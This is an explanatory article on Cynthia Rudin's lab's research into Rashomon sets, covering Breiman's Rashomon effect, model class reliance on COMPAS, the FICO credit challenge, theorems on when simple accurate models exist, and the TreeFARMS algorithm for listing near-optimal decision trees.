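# Cynthia Rudin's lab on the Rashomon set and the existence of simpler models

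## Many good models for one dataset (2001 to 2019)

Many different models often predict almost equally well on the same dataset. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her lab call these near-best models the Rashomon set. They argue that when the set is large, it probably contains a model simple enough for a person to read. If they are right, courts, hospitals and lenders that use models nobody can inspect are often giving up transparency without gaining accuracy.

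### Models, loss and black boxes

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case into a prediction. For example, a model might use a loan applicant's debts and payment history to predict whether the applicant will repay. A learning algorithm picks its model from a set called the model class, such as all decision trees of depth five. It compares the models by their loss, a number that measures how wrong their predictions are. The simplest loss is the share of cases a model gets wrong.

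Training loss is the loss on the data the algorithm learned from, and test loss is the loss on cases the analyst held back. A flexible enough model can overfit, which means it memorises chance patterns in its training data and has a low training loss but a high test loss. Analysts check for overfitting with cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

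A decision tree is a flowchart of questions. The answers lead each case to an end point, called a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree with seven leaves fits on an index card. A random forest takes a vote among a hundred or so trees, and boosted trees add up many small ones, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Both are too complicated to follow by eye. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for a person to follow, or if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is. An interpretable model is one whose whole reasoning a person can follow.

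### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The name goes back to Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley who helped develop random forests and CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. One (98% of statisticians, by his estimate) assumes a formula for how the data arose and estimates its coefficients. The other treats that process as unknown and judges a model by its predictions. Breiman argued against the first culture by pointing out that many different equations often reach about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give four accounts of the same crime.

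Breiman's easiest example is a linear equation. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting equations generally come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three possible ones. Only variable 8 appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He found similar variety in other kinds of models. Removing a random 2 or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error, and 100 runs of a small neural network from different starting points produced 32 distinct solutions of about equal quality.

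Breiman treated the existence of many good models mostly as a problem. Two statisticians could each fit a model to the same data, pass the standard checks, and reach different conclusions about which variables matter. One remedy he suggested was to average over many competing models, which makes the predictions more stable but the result too complex for a person to interpret.

In the same paper, Breiman expressed the belief that Rudin's lab later set out to overturn, that accurate models must be hard to interpret. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma. In his results, a forest misclassified 3.4% of the test cases on a letter-recognition task, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. On satellite data, the figures were 8.6% and 14.8%. The gap was much smaller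 on diabetes data, at 24.2% and 25.3%.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman confused CART with decision trees in general. CART chooses its splits by rule of thumb and never searches for the best tree, so a poor result from CART doesn't rule out a better tree of the same size. This argument seems right, and Rudin grants that computers of the time could hardly have done the search. But it doesn't show that a small tree could have matched the forest on the letters data. Rudin's claim is about noisy problems, such as predicting loan default or reoffending, where chance partly decides the outcome, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate image recognition.

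### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned Breiman's observation into something one can measure. Write F for the model class, L(f) for the loss of a model f on the training data, and f_best for the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + θ }

where θ, the tolerance, is how much worse than the best a model may be and still count as good.

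Suppose the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is 5 percentage points. Every model in the class with an error of up to 25% belongs to the set. Among 1,000 loan applicants, the best model makes 200 mistakes and a member of the set may make 250. Two members could make their 250 mistakes on entirely different people, in which case they would disagree about 500 of the 1,000 applicants. Researchers call this kind of disagreement predictive multiplicity. (Some papers multiply where this definition adds. A tolerance of 5% of the best loss would put the cut at 21%.)

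The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the model class that lies in the Rashomon set. If a class held a million trees and 20,000 of them met the 25% cutoff, the ratio would be 2%. For classes with infinitely many members, Semenova and colleagues compare volumes instead of counts. Both the set and the ratio depend on the analyst's choices. A large θ will make any Rashomon set look large, and because the definition uses training loss, a model can also qualify by overfitting.

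### How important can a variable be?

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici took up Breiman's problem of competing stories, in which good models disagree about which variables matter. They asked how much, and how little, any good model could depend on a given variable.

Their measure starts with a single model. Shuffling one variable's values among the cases removes its information about the outcome, and model reliance is the model's loss after shuffling divided by its loss before. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. An analyst can discard the variable with little increase in loss if even the top of the range is close to 1. If the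 bottom is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the variable.

Fisher and colleagues define the set a little differently from Semenova's later version. Because the best model is unknown, they measure the tolerance from a reference model chosen beforehand, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. For the same tolerance, this set contains every model in the set measured from the best model, so the range is at least as wide.

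They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. They could not see its formula, so they built models to predict the score itself from the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among the good models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on a second group of variables, made up of age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony, ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. So at least one good imitation of COMPAS does not rely on race and sex, while every good imitation relies on the second group.

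That is more than any single fitted model could establish, but it rests on the assumption that the class of imitations includes a good one that relies on race and sex, or on stand-ins for them, as heavily as COMPAS does, and outsiders cannot check this. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one, though a 56% rise in loss seems more than modest.

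### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

By this time many researchers took the Occam dilemma for granted. In her Duke dissertation, *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, Semenova (2024) calls the trade-off a longstanding belief in the community. Researchers who held this belief tended to keep the black box and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin traced the habit partly to charts such as one from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which showed explainability falling as accuracy rose. The chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

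Her main argument against such explanations is that they must be wrong in some cases if the black box is still needed. An explanation that always matched the black box would be an equally good model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and a defendant reading it cannot tell whether their own case is one of those.

Matching predictions would not be enough either, because the two models may reach them in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that imitates COMPAS can use race even if COMPAS does not. This is another case of the Rashomon effect, with the COMPAS score as the outcome to predict.

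Other objections are practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of forms will contain an error. The score also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know to allow for that. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, produced a model of three rules from the same Florida data. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin suggested a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

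The argument about faithfulness is hard to refute when the explanation is a second model that imitates the first. Whether interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes is an empirical question, and Rudin relied a good deal on experience to answer it. Her team had predicted electrical failures across New York City from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions. She wrote that she had not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. She also conceded that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and she made her strongest claims only for tabular data, where each column already means something.

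### The FICO credit data

A public test came in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the dataset contained about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 features each. Entrants had to predict whether an applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months. About half did, so guessing would be right about half the time.

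The Duke team ignored the instruction. It explained in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) that each of the 23 features was already meaningful, and that most algorithms perform almost the same on such data. The team built an interpretable "two-layer additive risk model", which sorts the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Within a group, each feature adds or subtracts points in steps. For example, an external risk estimate of 33, a low score and so a bad sign, adds 1.799 points, while one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The points in each group give a probability of default, and a weighted sum of the ten probabilities gives the final one. Where the direction of a feature's effect is known in advance, constraints enforce it, so a better external estimate can never raise the predicted risk.

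The entry won a recognition award. FICO drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the contest. A vice president said the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable."

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues used these data as the first example in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). The table gives each model's test accuracy and, where they measured it, how much the model's loss rises when they scramble one variable.

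| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate scrambled | Recent credit inquiries scrambled | Revolving debt burden scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| 8-layer neural network | 72.2% | – | – | – |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |
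| Seven-leaf decision tree | about 72% | – | – | – |

The accuracies vary by about two points from one test fold to the next, so their ranking means little. In 8.1 seconds, the lab's software found a tree that fits on an index card and is about as accurate as an eight-layer network.

The models differ far more in which features they use. Scrambling the revolving debt burden, roughly the share of available card credit that a person has used, raises the logistic regression's loss by 23% but does not change the additive model's. Two lenders with equally accurate models could thus refuse the same applicant for different reasons. However, credit features overlap, so a model that ignores the debt burden may get much the same information from another feature.

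Chen and colleagues trained every method twice, once on the original features and once on features cut into steps by the procedure they designed for the additive model. For the standard methods, the 2024 table lists only the accuracies on the cut features. On the original features, boosted trees scored 69.4% and logistic regression 69.9%, so the black boxes reached 72% with help from that procedure. The table also omits XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, which scored 73.2% on the cut features. These results still do not put a black box ahead, but they suggest that careful preparation of the features mattered more than the choice of algorithm, which is close to what Rudin had reported from New York. The data were also unusually well suited to simple models, since one of the 23 features, the external risk estimate, is itself a summary of other risk markers.

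Rudin had already sketched a reason why such ties might be common. With finite data, many models perform nearly as well as the best one. If these models are numerous and varied enough, some of them probably lie near a simpler function, which will then be about as accurate as they are. In 2018 this argument was informal, and the lab had not yet proved the step from a large, varied set of models to a simpler one.

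## Why simple accurate models should exist (2019 to 2023)

Finding a simple accurate model is usually much harder than finding a complex one. An analyst can fit a random forest in seconds, but finding the best tree with few leaves is generally NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. An analyst who doubts that a good simple model exists has little reason to look for one. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr asked whether one could show, before searching, that such a model is likely to exist. The paper is the published version of their 2019 work on Rashomon curves.

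### From a large set to a simple member

The argument compares a complex class of models, such as all boosted trees, with a simpler class inside it, such as all single trees. A model's true loss is its loss over the whole population that the data come from. Nobody can observe this loss directly.

Semenova and colleagues begin by assuming that at least one simple model has a true loss within a chosen tolerance of the best complex model's. They prove that the simple model with the lowest training loss will then do nearly as well as the best complex model. Suppose the best complex model has a true error of 20%, the tolerance is 5 points, and there are 10,000 cases and 100,000 simple models. With 99% confidence, the chosen simple model's training error will lie between 17.1% and 26.5%. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which simple model is good, but the theorem assumes that a good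 one exists, which is what the paper set out to show.

Their next theorem derives that assumption from the size of the Rashomon set. Suppose the N simple models are a random sample of the complex class, and the Rashomon ratio is R. Each simple model has probability 1 − R of falling outside the Rashomon set, so the probability that all of them do is about (1 − R)^N. For the whole result to hold with 99% confidence, R must be at least about 5.3/N.

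| Number of simple models | Rashomon ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0053% |
| 10,000 | 0.053% |
| 1,000 | 0.53% |

Simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, and Semenova and colleagues call the random-sampling assumption artificial. They suggest that some simple classes may still be spread through complex ones much as a random sample would be. But short trees, for example, could instead be clustered in a part of the complex class that the Rashomon set does not reach.

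### The packing argument

A third theorem replaces random sampling with two other conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that models with similar predictions have similar losses. Formally, if two models are a distance d apart, their losses on any case differ by at most K × d, for some fixed number K. In addition, every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within a distance δ. The proof is then a matter of counting:

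1. Choose as many models from the Rashomon set as possible, keeping every two of them more than 2δ apart. Call the number chosen B.
2. By assumption, each chosen model has a simple model within δ.
3. No simple model can be within δ of two chosen models, because those two would then be at most 2δ apart.
4. So there are at least B different simple models.

A larger and more varied Rashomon set can contain more models that are 2δ apart, so B increases. Semenova and colleagues conclude that the set contains at least B simple models.

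The proof doesn't quite establish that conclusion. It shows that there is a simple model near each chosen model, but if the chosen model only just meets the tolerance, its simple neighbour may exceed it. Smoothness limits the excess to Kδ, so the conclusion holds with a tolerance of θ + Kδ instead of θ.

A more serious worry is that the second condition assumes a great deal. If every good complex model has a simple model nearby, so does the best one, and that simple model is nearly as accurate. Semenova and colleagues in effect prove this in a supplement to the 2019 version. A simple model within θ/K of the best model has a loss at most θ higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the set, which mainly determines how many simple models there are once the assumption guarantees at least one.

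Semenova and colleagues address whether the assumption holds in practice by citing approximation theory, the study of how well one kind of function can imitate another. A decision tree gives one constant prediction in each region of the data, and such functions can imitate any reasonably smooth function if they have enough regions. But in one of the results they list, the guaranteed error shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of regions and d the number of features. With ten features, halving the guaranteed error takes about a thousand (2^10) times as many regions, which makes the tree too large for anyone to read.

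The smoothness condition also fails when the loss is the error rate. Suppose one model puts an applicant's chance of default at 51% and another at 49%. The models are almost identical, but only one predicts default, so one has a loss of 1 on this applicant and the other a loss of 0. The counting argument still works if distance is defined as the share of cases on which two models disagree, since their error rates cannot differ by more than that. But the assumption then becomes that some simple model agrees with the best model on, say, 95% of cases, which is very close to assuming the conclusion.

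### The experiment on 38 datasets

Because the conditions are so hard to check, evidence from real data is important. Semenova and colleagues ran five algorithms on each of 38 classification datasets from the public UCI repository: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio among decision trees of depth seven, which stood in for all five model classes. They counted a tree as good if its error was within 5 points of the lowest error that any of the algorithms achieved.

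For each cross-validation fold, they sampled 250,000 trees. Each tree split the data on randomly chosen features and took the labels for its 128 leaves from the training data. Since 128 leaves allow 2^128 possible labellings, they multiplied the share of good trees by 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, which is why the ratios are so tiny. They count a ratio of around 10^−37 or 10^−38 percent as large, and one of 10^−40 percent or less as small.

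The table shows the eight datasets they discuss in most detail. The third column gives the share of sampled trees that were good, before the multiplication.

| Dataset | Rashomon ratio | Good trees in the sample | Did the five algorithms perform alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 2.9 × 10^−37 % | 100% | Yes |
| Voting | 2.2 × 10^−37 % | 75% | Yes |
| HTRU_2 (pulsars) | 1.7 × 10^−37 % | 59% | Yes |
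| Mammographic Masses | 1.4 × 10^−37 % | 47% | Yes |
| Banknote | 8.9 × 10^−41 % | 0.03% | Yes |
| MNIST 4-9 (handwritten digits) | below 1.2 × 10^−42 % | almost none | Yes |
| Monks-2 (an artificial puzzle) | below 1.2 × 10^−42 % | almost none | No |
| Eye State | below 1.2 × 10^−42 % | almost none | No |

Among the 38 datasets, wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms came within about 5 points of one another, and training and test accuracy were also within about 5 points. This fits the theory, but some of the ratios may be large only because the features barely help predict the outcome. On Credit Card and two other datasets, every sampled tree was good. Trees that split at random are unlikely to do so well unless the features are weak predictors, in which case always predicting the more common outcome would be nearly as accurate as any other model.

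The measured ratios are far too small for the random-sampling theorem. Even the largest would require about 2 × 10^39 simple models, but there are fewer than 10^12 trees of depth three on 23 yes-or-no features. The measurements are probably far too low, though, because the sampler tries only one labelling for each set of splits. Relabelling a leaf that no training case reaches doesn't change the loss, so many other labellings must be good too. Semenova and colleagues use the ratios only to compare datasets, and they note that another sampling method could give different sizes. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the theorem.

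They also propose a quick test. An analyst runs several standard algorithms and, if they perform alike on new data, takes this as a sign that the Rashomon set is large and a simple model is worth searching for. The experiment found that algorithms perform alike when the Rashomon ratio is large, but the test relies on the converse. That fails on Banknote and MNIST 4-9, where the algorithms performed alike but the ratio was small. Semenova and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features may make some ratios look too small, since they add models to the class without adding good ones. On a breast cancer dataset, the ratio fell when they added random features and rose when they added copies of useful ones. This may well explain the exceptions, but it also means that the ratio depends on how the analyst prepares the data. Running several algorithms is still sensible, because if a small tree performs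 as well as a random forest, the analyst has already found a simpler model, whatever the size of the Rashomon set.

### When the Rashomon set is small

On 13 of the 38 datasets, the ratio was too small to measure. In some of these, such as Tic-tac-toe, a fixed rule determines the outcome with no randomness.

An artificial example shows that small decision trees can all be inaccurate even when the outcome follows a rule without noise. Suppose the outcome is "yes" whenever an odd number of ten yes-or-no features are "yes", and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. A tree that predicts after checking fewer than ten features is right half the time. To keep its error to 5%, it must check all ten features in at least 90% of cases. Each leaf reached that way covers one combination, so the tree needs at least 922 leaves. The rule itself can be stated in one sentence, so whether a problem has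 a simple solution depends on the model class as well as the data.

Rashomon sets can also be large when there is little noise, as they are for the Voting and HTRU_2 datasets. Semenova and colleagues studied a model in which one measurement follows a bell curve for each of two groups, and a threshold separates them. From their calculations, they conjecture that the Rashomon set is smallest when the centres of the curves are about two standard deviations apart, though part of this lacks a proof. If the curves move further apart, many thresholds fit in the gap between them. If they move closer together, every threshold misclassifies many cases, so shifting it adds few errors. Semenova and colleagues expect reoffending and loan default to resemble the second case, since many small chance events add up to the outcome.

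### From noise to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large for data about people. The explanation starts from label noise, which is randomness in the outcomes that no model can remove. For example, whether someone released from prison reoffends may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody knows on the day of release.

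The simplest kind of label noise flips each outcome with probability ρ. A model whose error was L then has an error of

L′ = (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ

If ρ is 20%, a model's error rises from 10% to 26%, and the variance of its loss on a single case, L(1 − L), rises from 0.09 to 0.19. A second model's error rises from 15% to 29%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 5 points to 3. With a tolerance of 3 points, the second model would be outside the Rashomon set before the noise and inside it afterwards.

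Higher variance makes training loss a less reliable guide to true loss. For models in the Rashomon set of true losses, Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, true loss exceeds training loss by at most

(2/3n) log(M/p) + √((2σ²/n) log(M/p))

where n is the number of cases, M the number of models in that set and σ² the largest variance among them. With 1,000 cases, a million models and 99% confidence, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit from 7.0 to 9.6 points. With 100,000 cases it goes only from 0.6 to 0.9. This is an upper limit, so the actual gap need not grow by as much. Still, it suggests that noise matters most when data are scarce.

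An analyst who sees a large gap between training and validation accuracy in cross-validation will tend to choose a simpler model class. To simulate this, Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets and let cross-validation choose the depth of a CART tree. As the noise increased, the gap between training and test accuracy at a fixed depth grew, and cross-validation chose shallower trees. Boosted models also needed fewer trees.

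This step is convincing for single trees, but analysts can also reduce variance by averaging many models, as Breiman suggested, which produces a forest instead of a shallower tree. A simpler model may also still be a black box, as when a boosted model drops from 200 trees to 100. And with enough data, the analyst may not simplify at all. With 20% label noise on the odd-number rule, the large tree would have an error of 20%, while a tree that never checked all ten features would still be wrong half the time.

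### Why a smaller class has a larger ratio

In the last step, the analyst's smaller class has a larger Rashomon ratio than the old one. Semenova and colleagues checked this on 19 datasets, using decision trees of depth one to seven and linear models with one to four features. The ratio fell as the models became more complex. Adding a level to a tree creates many new trees, most of which perform poorly.

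They also prove it for fully grown trees on yes-or-no features, under two main assumptions. First, there must be enough bad features that no tree built only from them is good. Second, in every good tree, each leaf must correctly classify at least θn more cases than it misclassifies, where n is the number of cases and θ is the tolerance. They write that both assumptions typically hold in practice.

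The assumption about leaves is much stricter than it sounds, especially for noisy data. With a tolerance of 5 points and trees of depth four, correct cases must outnumber incorrect ones in each of the 16 leaves by 5% of the data, or 80% in total. But a tree with an error of 30% is right on 70% of cases and wrong on 30%, a surplus of only 40%. With a tolerance of 1 point, such a tree can meet the assumption at depth five but not at depth six. The theorem therefore doesn't cover deeper trees on the noisy problems that motivate the argument, and the evidence for those trees comes from the experiment.

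A larger Rashomon ratio is also easy to overinterpret. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 40 trees of depth one and, if no path repeats a feature, 12,960 of depth two. If 2 of the depth-one trees and 130 of the depth-two trees are good, the ratios are 5% and 1%, although the larger class has 65 times as many good trees. The ratio is higher in the smaller class partly because the analyst has excluded most of the models. The standard also changes, because "good" now means close to the best model in the smaller class.

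The argument therefore depends mostly on the earlier step, in which the analyst finds that a simpler class predicts better on new cases. Rudin and colleagues later made a similar point, noting that the path leads to simpler functions even if it stops before the last step. The larger ratio is supposed to show that a still simpler model probably exists within the new class, but this relies on the 2022 theorems and their assumptions.

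### Noise with the model class held fixed

A shorter version of the argument leaves out the analyst's choice of class. Semenova and colleagues define a model's pattern as the list of predictions it makes on a dataset, and pattern diversity as the average share of cases on which two patterns from the Rashomon set differ, including each pattern's comparison with itself. The dissertation *In Pursuit of Simplicity* gives an example with four cases, whose true labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If a model may make one mistake, a threshold can produce the patterns 0111, 0011 and 0001. Their diversity by the formula is 2/9, or about 22%, though the dissertation prints twice that.

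More diversity means that the good models differ more from one another, so a simple one might be among them. Semenova and colleagues prove that label noise raises an upper limit on diversity, 2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ, where L is the lowest training error in the class and θ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the limit rises from 0.36 to 0.53 as L goes from 10% to 26%. But a higher limit doesn't show that diversity itself has risen, and the 0.53 limit adds no information because diversity can never exceed 0.5.

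Their experiment is more persuasive. They added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets and recounted the good trees of depth four, with 25 random draws at each noise level. On average, the numbers of good trees and distinct patterns both rose with the noise. Diversity rose on most datasets and stayed about the same on two, one of them the FICO credit data, probably because these were already noisy. Since the model class stayed the same, the ratio rose only because there were more good trees. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because 25% noise halves the expected gap between any two models, so a fixed tolerance then includes models that were twice as far from the best.

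The result does not hold for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Semenova and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for a fixed class of these models, the Rashomon ratio depends only on the features, so noise in the outcomes cannot change it. The 2023 paper proves that the ratio rises with noise in the features, which acts like a stronger penalty.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets more than theorems do. The abstract of *In Pursuit of Simplicity* makes a stronger claim, describing the work as a formal demonstration that accuracy and interpretability do not conflict for many datasets in high-stakes fields. The theorems alone do not establish this for any particular dataset, because someone must first check that their assumptions hold. But they give an analyst with noisy data a good reason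 to look for a simple model.

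## Listing every near-optimal decision tree (2022 to 2026)

An analyst who can list every good tree doesn't need a theorem to predict what the list contains. Making the list is difficult because there are so many trees to check. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of trees of depth four on 20 yes-or-no features at about 8.4 × 10^18. Checking a million of them a second would take more than 250,000 years.

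*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list the complete Rashomon set of sparse decision trees (trees with few leaves) on real datasets. TreeFARMS avoids checking most trees by proving that large groups of them cannot be good enough to be in the set.

The lab could already find the best small tree with an earlier program, GOSDT, and that tree's error determines whether small trees can match a black box. The list adds a choice among the trees that are nearly as good. It doesn't directly test the theory that a large Rashomon set contains simple models, because every tree on it is already small.

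### How TreeFARMS searches

TreeFARMS gives each tree a score, called its objective:

objective = error rate + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf raises the objective unless it corrects errors on at least 1% of the cases. TreeFARMS first runs GOSDT to find the lowest possible objective, then multiplies it by 1 + ε to get a threshold. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective is at or below that threshold. If the best tree has five leaves and an error of 15%, its objective is 0.20, and an ε of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.22. Another five-leaf tree can then have an error of up to 17%, while a seven-leaf tree can have at most 15%.

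TreeFARMS builds trees from the top down. A partial tree has some leaves with fixed predictions and some open leaves that the algorithm may still split. At best, the open leaves will add no errors. Suppose a partial tree has six leaves, and the fixed ones already misclassify 17% of all cases. Its objective will be at least 0.17 + 0.06 = 0.23, which is above the threshold. Further splits add leaves and cannot undo the fixed errors, so TreeFARMS discards this tree and skips all its extensions.

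TreeFARMS makes the test stricter by counting unavoidable errors in the open leaves in advance. If ten defendants have identical features and police later rearrested seven of them, any tree must make the same prediction for all ten and will get at least three wrong. A partial tree with six leaves and 14% fixed error scores only 0.20, but it fails if its open leaves contain unavoidable errors on another 3% of cases. The algorithm also looks one split ahead. A tree that scores 0.215 may qualify, but any split would add a leaf and raise the score to at least 0.225, which is too high to qualify.

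Different trees often lead to the same group of people. Checking age and then prior offences picks out the same young people with long records as checking them in the opposite order. TreeFARMS treats each such group of training cases as one subproblem and solves it once. A dependency graph records which subproblems each split leads to and the limits on how good each solution can be. GOSDT uses the same kind of graph but discards anything that cannot beat the best tree so far, while TreeFARMS keeps anything that might fall under the threshold. TreeFARMS also switches off two of GOSDT's shortcuts that would remove near-optimal trees.

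To extract the trees, the algorithm starts with the whole dataset and uses the threshold as the limit on a tree's objective value. For each split, it calculates how high the left subtree's value can be if the right subtree's is as low as possible, and vice versa. It then joins every pair of left and right subtrees whose total is within the limit.

Storing the results one by one would take too much memory, so TreeFARMS groups subtrees that cover the same cases and have the same objective. Xin and colleagues give an example with ten cases, a threshold of 0.40 and a first split that divides the cases in half:

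| Half of the data | Subtrees at 0.30 | Subtrees at 0.20 | Subtrees at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 2 |

There are 15 ways to pair a left subtree with a right one, but the algorithm has to check only six pairs of objectives. One pair, 0.30 + 0.20, exceeds the threshold, which rules out one tree. The algorithm stores the other 14 in three groups, with totals of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The reduction is much larger on real data, where millions of trees may share a few thousand possible objectives. The groups also make it easy to draw trees at random when the set is too large to write out.

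### How many trees there are

On the Monk2 puzzle, which has 169 cases, TreeFARMS found about 10^8 near-optimal trees in 46 seconds, with λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. In about the same time, a Bayesian method that samples plausible trees produced 488 distinct trees, of which only one or two on average were near-optimal. On the COMPAS data, which are used to predict rearrest within two years, TreeFARMS found about 265,000 near-optimal trees in three seconds. Random forests trained for as long contained about 200 of them, and CART, run repeatedly on resampled data, found about 140. At a looser setting (λ = 0.005 and ε = 0.15), there are 10^12 near-optimal trees for COMPAS.

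Xin and colleagues conclude that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set. That is true of most of their datasets, but less so of the FICO credit data, where TreeFARMS took 64 minutes to find about 81,000 trees and random forests found roughly 12,000 (15%) of them.

The size of the set also depends heavily on how the tolerance is defined. For the Congressional Voting data, the set contains only one tree even with ε = 0.15, although Semenova and colleagues measured a large Rashomon ratio there by sampling. They used a fixed tolerance of 5 percentage points, whereas the tolerance here is a percentage of the best objective, so it shrinks as that objective does. If the best tree had two leaves and an error of 4%, its objective would be 0.06, and 15% of that is 0.009, less than the 0.01 penalty for one more leaf.

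On the Monk2 puzzle, Semenova and colleagues found almost no good trees by sampling, but TreeFARMS found many. They compared trees with the best of five algorithms, some of them black boxes, while TreeFARMS compares each tree with the best sparse tree. A hundred million trees can be close to the best sparse tree even if none of them matches a black box.

### Using the list

With a complete list, an analyst can compute model class reliance exactly by measuring a variable's importance in every tree and taking the lowest and highest values. Xin and colleagues did this for a survey asking drivers whether they would accept a coupon for a bar. Two features describing how often a person goes to bars had the highest minimum and maximum importance, so they matter in every good tree. On COMPAS, features based on prior offences were very important to some good trees. Measuring a random quarter of the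 trees was usually enough to estimate the range.

The list can also be used to find trees that do well on measures other than accuracy. If 5% of applicants default, a model that predicts no defaults is 95% accurate but useless. The F1-score avoids this problem by combining the share of predicted defaults that are correct with the share of actual defaults that the model predicts. Xin and colleagues prove that a loose enough accuracy threshold captures every tree that is near-optimal by F1-score or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on the two outcomes. An analyst can therefore list the trees once and re-rank them by either measure.

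However, these guarantees may require a very loose threshold. Suppose 70% of cases are "yes" and the analyst wants every tree whose objective, based on balanced accuracy, is at most 0.30. Under the theorem, the analyst must list every tree whose accuracy-based objective is at most 0.42. That list would include many trees less accurate than always predicting "yes", which is wrong only 30% of the time.

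Another theorem covers changes to the data. If the best objective is 0.20 and the analyst removes any 1% of the cases, the best tree for the remaining data is guaranteed to be in the original set with ε = 0.1. An analyst can therefore check, without repeating the search, whether a small group of cases determines which tree is best.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) presented *TimberTrek*, a tool for browsing thousands of trees, which are too many to read one at a time. Researchers at Georgia Tech built it with Rudin's lab and others. It draws the set of trees as concentric rings. The innermost ring shows the features that trees check first, and a feature's segment is wider when more trees start with it. Users can click through to individual trees or filter them by accuracy, size and features.

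In their example, 1,365 trees on COMPAS have an objective value within 5% of the best. All of them use prior offences, and more than half split on prior offences first. Only 33 use neither age nor sex, and an analyst without the full list might never learn that these exist. Even in these 33, prior offences may partly act as a proxy for age. The data scientist who picks one of them in the paper is fictional, so the example shows what the tool can do but not whether it helps real users choose better models.

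### Faster algorithms

The 14 datasets that Xin and colleagues prepared had only 10 to 32 yes-or-no features each. The time and memory TreeFARMS needs can grow exponentially with the number of features and tree depth. Scale is a problem for exact methods in general. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) still call it an important challenge, despite large gains in the underlying software.

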